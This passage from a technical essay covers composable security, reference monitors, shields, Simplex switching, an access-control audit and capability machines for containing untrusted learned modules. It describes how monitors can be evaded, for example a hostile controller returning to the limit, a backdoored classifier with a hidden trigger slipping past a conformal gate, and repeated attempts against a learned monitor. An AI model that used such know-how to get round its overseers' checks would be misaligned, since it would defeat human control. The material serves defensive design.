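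For the pump, let r be a line that carries messages from the controller's port to the firmware's port, and let s be the same line with the clamp built in. In the protocol, the firmware attaches the clamp and the controller does nothing, which leaves its port open. An attack attaches an arbitrary controller M to that port. The left side is a line with the clamp at one end and M at the other. If we choose b = M, the right side is a clamped line with M on its port, which is the same drawing, so the conversion is secure for every M. The useful fact about the rates is that s can't deliver anything outside the range 2 to 10.

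### Why secure conversions compose

Suppose f securely converts r into s, and g securely converts s into t, where t has type Z. We want to show that g∘f securely converts r into t. Let h be any attack on g∘f that fits onto r.

1. By the sequence condition, h = g′∘f′, where f′ is an attack on f and g′ is an attack on g.
2. Since f is secure, there is an attack b on the bare wire with R(f′)r = R(b)s.
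3. A bare wire followed by g is just g. So b followed by g′ is an attack on g, again by the sequence condition.
4. Since g is secure, there is an attack c on the bare wire of type Z with R(g′∘b)s = R(c)t.

Putting these together, R(h)r = R(g′)R(f′)r = R(g′)R(b)s = R(c)t, which is what security requires.

The main step is the third, which counts the simulator for f as part of an attack on g. We can do this only because the attack model lets attackers combine their moves. Nothing in the argument depends on what is inside the boxes.

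The proof requires the attack model to meet the conditions, and some natural assumptions about learned modules don't meet them. Suppose a designer lets 𝒜(f) contain every process that departs from f in at most 1% of runs. Two such processes in sequence can depart from the intended composite in almost 2% of runs, so the combination can fall outside 𝒜(g∘f), and the third step fails. The same happens if the designer assumes that only one stage of a pipeline misbehaves in any run. The maximal model avoids this problem because it sets no limit on how often or in how many stages modules misbehave.

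The same argument works for the parallel case. An attack on f⊗g splits into f′, g′ and a joint attack h′ on their outputs. We replace f′ and g′ with their simulators and leave h′ unchanged. This gives an attack on the two ideal resources in parallel that has the same effect as the original.

A corollary shows that if protocols secure against one attack model can be joined freely, and so can those secure against another, then so can protocols secure against both. Cryptographers often want security against any dishonest group of up to, for example, a third of the parties, and the corollary covers this case without a new composition theorem. Broadbent and Karvonen suggest that the models could also be of different kinds, with some groups fully malicious and others malicious but with limited computing power.

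### One attack can stand for all of them

It is often enough to check the equation for a few attacks, even though there may be infinitely many. A set of attacks on f is called *initial* if the attackers can produce every other attack on f by carrying out one from the set and then acting on the result. In symbols, every attack on f has the form b∘a, with a in the set and b in 𝒜(id).

If the equation holds for a, so that R(a)r = R(c)s for some c, then R(b∘a)r = R(b∘c)s. The attack b∘c is in 𝒜(id), so the equation also holds for b∘a, and so we only have to check the initial set.

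When the dishonest parties may do anything together, the initial set can contain a single attack, in which they attach bare wires that pass every message straight through. This is the dummy adversary from universal composability. In the one-time pad, this means Eve only reads the ciphertext. The security proof is then the same as for the four-bit message. The ciphertext is uniformly random, so Eve could have produced it herself. Broadbent and Karvonen draw this proof as a short series of diagrams, and it works for any finite group of messages.

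### Two modules that each hold half a secret

Security against each of two modules doesn't imply security against both together. Suppose the owner of a secret bit x flips a coin to get u, gives u to module M₁, and gives v = x XOR u to module M₂. The protocol requires each module to discard its share, and the ideal resource gives the modules nothing.

If only M₁ is dishonest, it has one bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever x is, so a simulator can produce that bit by flipping a coin. The same holds if only M₂ is dishonest, because without u, v is also equally likely to be 0 or 1. The security equation holds exactly in both cases.

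If M₁ and M₂ act jointly, they can compute u XOR v, which equals x. The simulator would have to produce two bits whose XOR is x without access to x. If x is chosen at random, the simulator succeeds only half the time, so the equation fails. In the formalism, two colluding modules count as a single party with the maximal model.

The shares also fail when the modules cannot communicate with each other. Broadbent and Karvonen can describe this case by giving each module its own maximal model, with no wire between them. Each module can still pass its share out through its own port, and the equation compares everything that comes out of both ports. Anyone who later collects both shares has the secret. So a designer who relies on this scheme has to assume that at most one module is dishonest, or guarantee by other means that the shares are never brought together.

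### Adding up small errors

Most real protocols are only approximately secure, so Broadbent and Karvonen add a distance between resources, typically the largest difference any permitted observer could detect in the probability of some outcome. A conversion is ε-secure if it is accurate to within ε when everyone follows the protocol, and if every attack has a simulator that brings the two sides of the equation within ε of each other. They prove that joining an ε-secure conversion to an ε′-secure one, in sequence or in parallel, gives an (ε + ε′)-secure conversion.

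If a system has 50 parts with an error of 0.0001 each, the total error is at most 0.005. If the ideal system never delivers an overdose, the real one does so with probability at most 0.005 in one run, however the attackers coordinate the failures. If the failures were independent, the bound would be about 0.00499, which is only slightly lower. But errors also add up over repeated runs, so after 200 runs the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

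The proof follows the four steps above, with distances in place of equations. It needs one new assumption, that attaching the same box to two resources never moves them further apart. The assumption can fail if a box has more computing power than the observer. For example, an efficient observer may not be able to tell two ciphertexts apart until somebody attaches a box that breaks the encryption. The designer must therefore limit protocols and attacks, including learned modules, to computations that the observer could also do.

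Broadbent and Karvonen show that a translation into another category preserves exact security if it respects joining in sequence and in parallel. If ordinary computation translates into quantum computation in this way, a protocol with exact security against ordinary attackers also has it against quantum ones. A protocol that relies on attackers having limited computing power has no such guarantee, because a quantum computer may efficiently solve a problem that an ordinary one can't.

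### What no protocol can build

The diagrams can also be used to prove impossibility results. The previous section explained why no protocol achieves universally composable commitments without setup. Broadbent and Karvonen derive this impossibility from wiring alone, in any category where wires can be bent so that an output becomes an input. This is a natural requirement for systems that exchange messages in both directions.

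Suppose Alice and Bob try to build a two-party resource r from nothing but a channel between them, and the result is secure if either one cheats. If Bob cheats by leaving his end of the channel open, security gives a simulator that turns r into Alice's half of the protocol. If Alice does the same, another simulator turns r into Bob's half. Now join the two halves along the channel. The result is the original protocol, which equals r. But it also equals two copies of r with a box g between them, where g contains the two simulators. So r must satisfy

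Alice — r — Bob = Alice — r — g — r — Bob.

A commitment can't satisfy this equation. When Alice commits to a bit in the left copy, g receives a notification but not the bit. Bob should be notified immediately, so g has to commit to some bit in the right copy. If Alice's bit is random, g's bit matches it at most half the time. An observer can see any mismatch when Alice opens her commitment, and can therefore tell the two sides apart with probability at least 1/2. This also rules out approximate versions.

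In these terms, a setup assumption is another starting resource. A bare channel cannot be securely converted into a commitment, but a common reference string can.

Broadcasting fails for three parties who have only private channels between each pair. Suppose Bob wants to send the same bit to Alice and Charlie, and any one of the three may cheat. Take Alice's program, Charlie's program and two copies of Bob's, and connect them in a ring, in the order Alice, Bob 1, Bob 2, Charlie. Tell Bob 1 to broadcast 0 and Bob 2 to broadcast 1. We can now read the same ring in three ways:

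| Who is cheating | Programs the cheat runs | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie | Bob 2 and Charlie | Alice receives 0 |
| Alice | Alice and Bob 1 | Charlie receives 1 |
| Bob | Bob 1 and Bob 2 | Alice and Charlie receive the same bit |

All three conclusions are about the same system, and they contradict each other. The result resembles the impossibility result for three Byzantine generals. A designer with three untrusted modules can avoid it by having the wrapper broadcast, but must then trust that broadcast too.

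### A type is only a label

The rules for joining boxes require matching types, which might seem to protect the system. If we label the controller's output wire "number from 2 to 10", a controller that sends 400 doesn't fit the diagram. We could even conclude that the firmware is unnecessary and delete it.

Broadbent and Karvonen explicitly reject this reasoning. They let 𝒜(f) contain processes whose types differ from those of f, because attackers can't be expected to respect the type system. In their example, a party told to discard something formally has no output wire afterwards, but a dishonest party may keep it and use it. This matters for the secret-sharing scheme above, because if attackers had to respect the types, M₁ and M₂ would have to discard their shares and the scheme would be trivially secure.

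So a type on a wire protects the system only if something enforces it. In the pump, the firmware enforces it. A physical limit could also do this, such as a line that can carry only eight bits at a time, which limits each transmission to 256 values whatever the module outputs.

Anything the starting resource r rules out is also an assumption about the real world. Diffie–Hellman key exchange, for example, is secure in this framework if Alice and Bob start with channels that Eve can read but not write to. If every message instead passes through Eve, she can impersonate each of them to the other and share a key with each. The formalism handles both cases correctly, but it can't show which channel the engineers have installed. Broadbent and Karvonen warn that any adversarial behaviour a model assumes away leaves room for side-channel attacks, such as those that exploit timing or power use.

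Even mathematicians can overlook mismatched connections. Farshim, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) found in *UC, Categorically* that Canetti's 2020 account of his simpler model let a designer replace a protocol with one that lacked some of its machines, so the rest of the system might call a machine that was no longer there. They corrected the condition to require that the connections match exactly, and a recent tutorial by Canetti does the same. *UC, Categorically* also recommends that the ideal functionality itself block any port with no counterpart in the real protocol, because this makes the restriction part of the specification.

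### Putting a learned module in the attacker's place

To apply the theorem, a designer treats the learned module as a party with its own port and gives it the maximal attack model. The wrapper gets the minimal attack model because the designer trusts it to run as written. Every path from the module to the rest of the world must appear as a port on the starting resource. The module can be any process in the category, which should include a neural network running on an ordinary computer if the category contains everything such a computer can do.

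Building that category is difficult. Broadbent and Karvonen want processes that can use randomness, receive messages at unpredictable times, run for an undetermined number of rounds, and gain or lose participants along the way, and they want the mathematics to stay manageable. These aims conflict. Computer scientists usually describe unpredictable timing by listing everything that could happen, without probabilities, but cryptographers need to bound the probability of a successful attack. Cryptographers often let the adversary decide when each message arrives, which isn't always realistic and makes the models harder to compose. The categories in Broadbent and Karvonen's own examples have a fixed number of parties and rounds.

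Farshim and colleagues model real machines more closely, using a category whose boxes are networks of interactive Turing machines. Each machine has an extra port for the adversary, and the machines in a real protocol must hand over control and reveal their state when the adversary tells them to. We would want a different rule for the pump, since its firmware never hands over control. Farshim and colleagues prove that their definition of security matches Canetti's for systems with a fixed set of parties and sessions, and they derive his composition theorem from a short sequence of diagrams.

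Canetti observed that his theorem can fail if no single machine of the permitted kind can simulate a whole network of them. Farshim and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the environment be one machine. In their category, the environment and the adversary can both be networks, so the theorem holds even if no single machine can simulate a network. The designer of a system with many learned modules can therefore treat them all as one adversary without first merging them into one machine.

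They don't cover the full version of universal composability, in which new machines can join while the system runs, and they report that existing tools from category theory are poorly suited to it. The theorem therefore doesn't yet cover systems whose modules start further modules. There is also no single general theory to extend yet, since neither the 2026 framework nor Broadbent and Karvonen's is a special case of the other.

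Usefulness is missing because, as before, nobody has specified what a good controller does. Under the minimal attack model, f is the only possible attack on f, and the simulator must be a bare wire. The security equation then becomes R(f)r = s, which means the protocol works when everyone follows it. For the pump, we prescribed a bare wire as the controller's box, so the equation only confirms that an open port stays open.

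## What can a trusted monitor enforce by blocking or replacing actions?

The composition theorem assumes a wrapper, and the only example so far is a few lines of pump firmware that clamp one number. Many specifications depend on what has already happened or what could happen next, and there are some that no wrapper can enforce. The firmware is a simple example of a *monitor*, a trusted component that checks each proposed action and allows, blocks or replaces it.

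### Three demands on a monitor

Anderson's panel required a reference monitor to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough that people can test and analyse it completely. Anderson showed how a real product, a Honeywell computer of the time, could fail all three requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file. Most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

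Anderson wrote that if the check is suspended for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same demands. Suppose the drug pump has a maintenance mode in which a technician's tablet drives the motor directly. The tablet's software then belongs to the trusted computing base, even if technicians use that mode only once a year.

A monitor also has to see actions in a form that shows what they do. An AI agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a click at a given point on the screen may open a message or delete an account. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* describes ceLLMate, which instead checks the requests the browser sends to websites. The agent can affect a website only through these requests, and a rule such as "no deletions" is much easier to write for requests than for clicks.

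### What a monitor can enforce by halting

The simplest monitor watches a program's steps and stops the program just before it takes a forbidden step. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. His proof depends on what the monitor can observe.

- It sees one run at a time, so it must judge each run by itself. This excludes secrecy, which requires comparing runs.
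- It can't see the future. If a run so far is unacceptable, the monitor must stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the program might never take that step.
- It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it at all.

Together, these conditions amount to the definition of a safety property.

Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states, a starting state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and each step. If the rule gives no next state, the monitor halts the program. His smallest example enforces "no message is sent after a file has been read":

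| State | Program reads a file | Program sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Move to "file read" | Stay | Stay |
| File read | Stay | Halt | Stay |

If a program sends a message, reads a file, does some arithmetic and tries to send another message, the monitor allows the first three steps and halts the program before the fourth. The monitor's table doesn't depend on what is inside the program, so the guarantee holds for every module M. But it holds only if the definition of "sends a message" covers every way the program can send one. Schneider warns that there may be many, some of them deep inside the program.

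Halting monitors are easy to combine. If two run side by side, the program must satisfy both policies. A monitor for a strict policy also enforces every weaker one, though it may stop runs that the weaker policy would have allowed, and in the extreme case it stops every run.

A monitor cannot enforce some safety properties by stopping the program. For example, a policy might say that nobody may wait more than ten seconds for a printer. The deadline makes this a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is measured in program steps instead, a monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no more steps.

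### What changes when the monitor may edit

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require a monitor to be *sound*, meaning that everything it outputs satisfies the property, and *transparent*, meaning that it preserves any run that already satisfied the property. The ordinary firmware is both. The pump that always delivers 2 units an hour is sound but not transparent, because it changes an acceptable 7 to a 2.

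A halting monitor that meets both requirements can enforce exactly the safety properties that allow a program to do nothing, provided a computer can decide whether each finite run is acceptable. Ligatti and colleagues then considered *edit automata*, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. The pump firmware does this when it drops a proposed 400 and delivers 10.

An edit automaton can enforce more than a halting monitor because it can hold actions back. Replacing one action with another adds little, as Schneider had already noted. Suppose an agent transfers money by withdrawing it from one account and then depositing it in another, and the specification allows only complete transfers. A halting monitor would have to block every withdrawal, and therefore every transfer, because the agent might stop before making the deposit. An edit automaton can show the agent a successful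 withdrawal, hold the real one, and release both actions when the agent attempts the deposit. If the agent never attempts it, neither account changes.

Edit automata can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, provided that doing nothing satisfies the property and a computer can decide whether any given finite run is acceptable. In a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. Renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties, and the transfer rule, which is neither. One of the liveness properties is "a program that does anything must eventually write to the audit log". The monitor can enforce this by holding everything back until the log entry appears. If a hostile module never writes the entry, nothing gets out, and doing nothing satisfies the property, so the monitor has enforced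 it even though the entry was never written.

"Every file that is opened is eventually closed" is not a renewal property if there are several files. A program could always open the next file before closing the previous one. It would eventually close every file, but some file would always be open, so the monitor could never safely release the actions it was holding.

Holding actions back works only if the rest of the world doesn't have to react to them. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email. Delay can also change an action's effect, as with an order to buy shares at today's price. The monitor may also lack a secret key that it needs to insert an action itself. These limits matter in practice because many tasks people want AI agents to do involve outside services.

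### Shields computed from a model

A monitor can't make a drug pump or a drone safe by halting it. If the pump stops, the patient's drug level keeps falling, and if the drone's program stops, the drone falls. The monitor can observe these events but can't block them, so it has to make sure that a safe action will still be available at the next step. To do that, it needs a model of how the surroundings can behave.

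*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes computing such a monitor, called a *shield*, from a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements with words such as "always" and "until". The designer divides the variables into those that the environment sets and those that the system sets, and an algorithm looks for a system that satisfies the specification whatever the environment does (*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). If it finds a shield, the learned agent and the shield together never violate the specification.

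Take a simplified pump that gives 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units each hour. A dose takes an hour to reach the blood. In the meantime, the body removes 1, 2 or 3 units, and nobody can predict which. The specification requires the level in the blood to stay between 3 and 10.

Let s be the current level plus the dose on its way. The level an hour from now will be s minus what the body removes, so it is certain to be in range only if s is between 6 and 11. A patient at level 9 with 4 units on the way is within the limits now, but the level may reach 12, and no later dose can prevent that. The shield must prevent such states.

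If the pump now gives a dose u, the next value of s will be between s + u − 3 and s + u − 1. To keep it from 6 to 11, the dose must satisfy

9 − s ≤ u ≤ 12 − s.

For every s from 6 to 11, at least two of the five doses satisfy this, so the calculation is finished. If a state had no safe dose, the algorithm would discard it too and repeat the check until it found no more states to discard.

Suppose the level is 7 and 3 units are on the way, so s is 10. The safe doses are 0, 1 and 2. The controller proposes 4, and the shield gives 2 instead. No fixed range of doses would work, because 4 is safe when s is 8 or less, and 0 is safe only when s is 9 or more.

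Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. It can act before the learner, supplying a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, correcting an action only if it would violate the specification. They want protection during training as well as in use, and they discuss what a shield must satisfy for the learner to keep its usual guarantees of eventually finding a good policy. An untrusted module could propose an action that isn't on the list, so the wrapper still has to check its choice.

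The calculation can also show that no shield exists. If the pump could give at most 2 units an hour, there would be no safe dose at s = 6, which needs at least 3. After discarding that state, the algorithm would find no safe dose at 7, then none at 8, until no states were left, because the pump could not keep up with a body that removes 3 units every hour.

The trusted computing base must also include the model of the patient. For example, if the patient's kidneys fail and the body removes nothing for two hours, the shield's own choice of 2 units raises the level from 7 to 10 and then to 12.

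### Simplex and the switching condition

Computing a shield this way requires a model small enough to search. For robots and aircraft, whose position and speed vary continuously, engineers often use the *Simplex architecture* instead. It has a capable but unverified controller, a simple verified fallback controller, and a switch that selects between them. This kind of checking during operation is called *runtime assurance*, and it predates the current interest in shields for learned systems.

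The guarantee depends on the switching condition. A state is *recoverable* if the fallback, starting there, would keep the system safe from then on. The switch checks the system at regular intervals and leaves the learned controller in charge only if every state the system could reach before the next check, under any commands, is recoverable. Otherwise the fallback takes over. If the system starts in a recoverable state, it always remains in one, whatever learned controller is used, because either the controller can't take it anywhere else before the next check or the fallback is already in charge.

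Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall. Its learned controller can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared, the fallback brakes at 4, and the switch checks ten times a second. If the robot is 1.2 metres from the wall and moving at 3 metres per second, the switch must hand control to the fallback immediately, even though the robot needs only 1.125 metres to stop. If the switch waited for the next check, the learned controller could accelerate to 3.2 metres per second and cover 0.31 metres. The robot would then need 1.28 metres to stop and would have only 0.89, so it would hit the wall at about 1.8 metres per second.

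With speed v, distance d to the wall, maximum acceleration a, braking rate b and time T between checks, the learned controller may stay in charge only if

d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b).

The first two terms are the distance the robot could cover before the next check, and the last is the distance it would then need to brake. At 3 metres per second, the limit is 1.59 metres.

This caution slows the robot down. Half a metre from the wall, the robot could brake in time from 2 metres per second, but the switch lets the learned controller drive at no more than about 1.5. If the switch checked a hundred times a second, the limit would rise to about 1.9. More frequent checks therefore allow higher speeds without requiring more trust in the learned controller. But if a wet floor halved the braking rate, the proof would no longer apply, because the robot would need 2.56 metres to stop from 3.2 metres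 per second.

A shield usually changes one action and leaves the learned controller in charge, whereas Simplex gives a fallback controller full control until the system is well clear of danger. The fallback may be crude, such as a full stop. A hostile learned controller could drive straight back to the limit every time it regained control, so the robot would keep braking safely but never deliver anything.

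### A shield is as good as its list

In these examples, the specification is a range or a distance. Many organisations instead have a written policy, and somebody must turn its sentences into rules that a monitor can enforce. The preprint *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) examines how well this works.

In the systems studied, a learned classifier helps decide who may do what, based on facts about the user, the document and the requested action. A shield runs last. It refuses every request on a list H of forbidden requests and passes on the classifier's decision for all others.

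They prove in their first lemma that the system never grants a request in H, whatever the classifier proposes. They also prove that the shield changes nothing outside H, so the classifier wrongly grants requests there exactly as often as it would without a shield. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati don't claim that this is a deep result, since it follows directly from how the shield works. The shield's usefulness therefore depends entirely on how accurately H captures the requests that should be denied.

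The lemma assumes that the shield reads each request correctly. Suppose a user's record has a missing field, and the shield therefore fails to recognise a forbidden request. Let ε be the probability that this happens, given that the request is truly in H. When the shield recognises the request, it refuses, and when it doesn't, the classifier decides. So

Pr[grant | request in H] ≤ ε,

with equality (for ε above zero) only if the classifier grants every request that the shield missed.

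Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tested this bound on an artificial policy they wrote. When fields were missing, the shield failed to recognise 59.8% of forbidden requests. An ordinary trained classifier refused most of those, so the system granted only 2.8% of forbidden requests. When they replaced that classifier with one that approves every request, the system granted all 59.8%. Testing with only the ordinary classifier would have understated the worst case by a factor of about 21.

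The opposite mistake, reading a harmless request as forbidden, only causes refusals. In another test the shield made this mistake on 44% of harmless requests and still granted nothing in H. Combining both kinds of misreading into one error rate would have overstated the danger.

#### Most of the transcribed rules were wrong

The main part of the audit concerns H itself. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati used five public policies, the largest with 794,250 possible requests. One of them read the prose description of each policy and wrote down the prohibitions as precise rules. Three language models, Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, did the same without access to the formal policy. A program then compared every rule with every possible request. A rule was *sound* if it blocked no request that the formal policy grants.

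For explicit restrictions, such as "only X may do Y", 16 of the author's 23 rules (70%) were unsound. The rates for the three models were 50%, 58% and 66%. The writers had mostly copied the policy sentences faithfully. For example, one policy says that only the sales department can send, view or search invoices, and all four writers turned this into a ban on everyone else. But another rule in the same bank's part of the policy lets auditors read invoices. The word "only" applied to one subsection, while the formal policy grants a request if any rule anywhere allows it. Other rules accounted for 97% of the wrongly blocked requests that the researchers could trace.

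If a company had installed the four lists without checking them, the lists would have withheld between 16% and 78% of what the two policies with such restrictions grant. The system would have reported no error, because a wrong refusal looks the same as a correct one. Sampling can easily miss the problem too. If a rule wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 requests, a random sample of 1,000 misses all of them about half the time. The complete check took a fraction of a second on a 2014 laptop.

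Of the 113 rules the models wrote, 12 had the opposite fault and blocked nothing, because they covered no possible request. One sentence restricted "registered private receivers", but every private receiver in that system was unregistered. Such a rule passes the soundness check automatically, so Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also require each rule to cover at least one request.

They then put the author's lists into a working system with a trained classifier. In the table, "wrong grants" is the share of requests granted among those the policy refuses, and "withheld" is the share refused among those it grants.

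| System | E-Document: wrong grants | E-Document: withheld | Workforce: wrong grants | Workforce: withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 30.3% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| Shield with checked list | 28.4% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| Shield with unchecked list | 8.0% | 53.8% | 15.8% | 58.0% |

The unchecked list looks better if only wrong grants are counted. The checked list fully met the lemma's guarantee. Without the checked list, the classifier granted 41% of the listed requests for E-Document and 21% for Workforce. With it, the shield blocked all of those grants and no legitimate ones. But the checked list covers only 4.2% of possible E-Document requests, so most wrong grants remain, and a hostile classifier could grant every request outside the list.

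These rates cover only two policies, because the other three contain no explicit restrictions, and one researcher and three models from the same company wrote the rules. The rates therefore don't show how often professional policy writers make this mistake. The individual errors are still real, because the program found specific requests that each policy grants but the rule blocks.

#### Deciding who answers

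The systems in the audit also have a switch, a little like the one in Simplex. Rules extracted from past access logs answer some requests, and the classifier answers the rest. If the rules cover a share c of requests, using them changes the overall error rate by

c × (error of the rules − error of the classifier),

where both errors refer to the covered requests. The extracted rules, unlike a Simplex fallback, come with no proof, so the difference can go either way.

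Replacing the classifier with rules can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. These policies refuse most possible requests, and the two most common ways of selecting rules produced sets with only one kind of verdict in all 24 combinations that Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati tried. On E-Document, a set that always refused made no wrongful grants but refused every legitimate request. The classifier granted 30% of the requests it should have refused and refused about 6% of the legitimate ones. Only one selection method beat the classifier on both errors, and only for one of the classifier's four versions. On Workforce, no method did. A designer therefore has to decide how many wrongful refusals are as bad as one wrongful grant before switching to rules.

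### When the monitor is itself a learned model

A checked list may cover little, whereas a second learned model used as the monitor can judge requests that nobody thought to list. But the guarantee then depends on that model, so the model becomes part of the trusted computing base. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* compares this with an ordinary processor feature that marks some memory as data, which the processor must never run as a program. If the feature worked only with some probability, it would be a poor foundation for security.

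Suppose a learned monitor misses 1% of forbidden actions. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts gets at least one past it with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attackers can do better by searching systematically for inputs that the model misclassifies as harmless. The paper suggests checking the model's decisions against reliable outside information. SkillFence, for example, uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's misunderstandings. But according to the paper, provable defences built on such a model are unlikely and may be impossible.

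Statistical guarantees are still possible under stronger assumptions. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati used a *conformal gate*, which compares each new request with n past requests that the policy refuses. The classifier scores each request by how grantable it looks. If k of the past requests score at least as high as the new one, the gate allows a grant only if (k + 1)/(n + 1) is at most a chosen limit α. When the new request statistically resembles the past ones, the probability of wrongly granting it is at most α.

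With α at 1%, the gate kept wrong grants at about 1% on both policies, far below anything the shield achieved. But it withheld 70% of legitimate requests on E-Document and 22% on Workforce. The guarantee applies only to the average over all requests the policy refuses. If the most dangerous requests make up 5% of those, the gate could grant a fifth of the dangerous ones and still keep the overall rate at 1%.

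A hostile classifier can break the statistical assumption. If it contains a hidden trigger of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, it can score all past requests normally but give the top score to a request that contains the trigger, and the gate will then allow the grant. This is why Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati put the shield after the gate. The gate reduces ordinary mistakes outside the list, and even if the gate fails, the shield still refuses everything it recognises from the list.

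A learned model can enter the trusted computing base even when the monitor is ordinary code. If a user asks an agent to post a comment on one particular issue in a software project, the monitor should let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and do nothing else. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that nobody can write this policy in advance, because it depends on the request. If a language model writes it, the monitor will enforce whatever the model wrote. The three models in the access-control audit had a similar job, and at least half of their explicit restrictions were wrong. A program could catch those errors by comparing the rules with a complete formal policy, but a one-sentence request doesn't provide one.

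## How far can restricted channels limit what a module reaches or reveals?

A monitor protects a system only if the module can't get around it, for example by overwriting the pump firmware's limit of 10 in shared memory. The designer therefore has to limit what the module can affect. Limiting what it can disclose is a separate aim, because a module can leak data it is allowed to read.

### References that carry authority

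On an ordinary processor, a program can treat any number as a memory address and try to write there. On a *capability machine*, it needs a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that carries authority over a stretch of memory. *Cerise* (Georges, Guéneau and colleagues, 2021) models a capability as four values (p, b, e, a). The permission p specifies what the holder may do, such as read only (ro) or read and write (rw). The capability covers the addresses from b up to, but not including, e, and currently points to address a. The processor marks each capability with a tag that software can't set, so a program can't make one by writing the right numbers. It can only derive new capabilities from those it already has, with the same authority or less.

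Suppose the pump firmware keeps the limit of 10 at address 500 and reads the controller's proposals from address 600. The firmware gives the controller the capability (rw, 600, 601, 600). The controller can store any number at 600. If it points the capability at 500 and tries to write, the processor stops the program because 500 is out of range.

A *sentry* capability protects code as well as data. Its holder can't read the memory it covers and can only jump to one fixed entry point. This would protect the banking function described earlier, where an attacker skipped the PIN check by jumping into the middle of the code.

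### A theorem about every program

A program can have indirect authority. For example, if it has read-only access to a block of memory, it can read a capability stored there that lets it write elsewhere. Georges and colleagues therefore define which values are *safe to share* with unknown code by following everything the code could reach from them. The definition refers to *invariants*, which are conditions on memory that the trusted code needs to stay true.

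- An ordinary number is always safe.
- A read-write capability is safe if every cell in its range always holds a safe value and no invariant restricts the cell further.
- A read-only capability is safe if every cell in its range always holds a safe value. An invariant may restrict these cells further, because the holder can't change them.
- A sentry capability is safe if the code behind it preserves every invariant, whatever safe values the caller supplies and however often it calls.

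For example, the firmware relies on address 500 always containing 10. A read-only capability for that cell is safe to share, but a read-write one is not, because the holder could write 100.

The main theorem is that any capability that is safe to share is also *safe to execute*. This means that if the registers start with safe values, the machine can run any code in the capability's range without breaking an invariant.

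The proof depends on the machine's instructions, not on that code. Every program runs one instruction at a time, so it is enough to check that no instruction can ever give a program more authority than it already had. If some instruction could extend a range ending at 601 to end at 602, the proof would fail at that instruction and expose a fault in the machine's design.

Georges and colleagues apply the theorem to a complete system under several assumptions. The trusted program and the unknown code occupy separate regions of memory. The unknown region contains no capabilities, only numbers, which can encode any instructions. The trusted program runs first, and the registers contain only numbers and a capability for each region. The invariant concerns only the trusted program's memory and holds at the start, and there is a proof that the trusted program preserves it. Under these assumptions,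 the invariant holds at every later step. A designer can treat both a network's weights and the software that evaluates them as unknown code, so a bug in that software can't break the invariant either.

Georges and colleagues count a machine failure as safe, since a stopped machine can't corrupt anything. Their theorem also allows the unknown code to run forever without giving control back. Neither outcome is acceptable if the pump's firmware and controller share a processor. The limit of 10 would still hold, but the firmware could no longer deliver the minimum of 2. The engineer would need either a second processor or a timer that the controller can't switch off, and a separate proof that it works.

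### From model machines to real ones

Huyghebaert, Keuchel and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing, Verifying and Applying ISA Security Guarantees as Universal Contracts*, propose making such theorems part of the definition of an instruction set, the specification that chip designers and programmers share. A *universal contract* holds for all code, whereas a contract in program verification normally describes one piece of code. Software verified against the universal contract stays secure on every processor that respects it. Chip designers can recheck the contract whenever they add an instruction.

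Huyghebaert and colleagues proved one contract for a small capability machine and another for a version of RISC-V, an open instruction set, that has no capabilities. On the RISC-V machine, privileged software divides memory into regions and sets what ordinary code may do in each. Under the contract, ordinary code can touch only the memory these settings allow. But an error or a request from that code passes control to a privileged handler, so anyone who relies on the contract must also prove that the handler is safe. Huyghebaert and colleagues did this for a tiny operating-system kernel. Their RISC-V machine has two protected regions instead of the usual 16 or 64, and no virtual memory. The contracts cover only integrity through direct channels, so they don't address secrecy or timing.

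Scale has been a serious obstacle to such proofs. Huyghebaert and colleagues report that an earlier proof for a machine with just 19 instructions took about 7,000 lines, while specifications of industrial instruction sets have tens or hundreds of thousands of lines. In *Morello-Cerise*, Hammond, Almeida and colleagues (2025) still proved that one example program keeps its private state intact against arbitrary code on a full-scale model of Morello, Arm's prototype capability processor. The model is sequential, so it doesn't cover several processors running at once.

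A contract for unknown code can also rule out some forgeries. In *Cerisier*, Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues (2026) study processors that can certify a component's identity using a hash of its code. In their main example, a client receives a known component's result through an untrusted program. They prove that, whatever this program does, the client accepts only results that the known component could correctly have produced. An untrusted module could therefore carry such results but could not pass off its own as genuine.

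### Several modules and borrowed access

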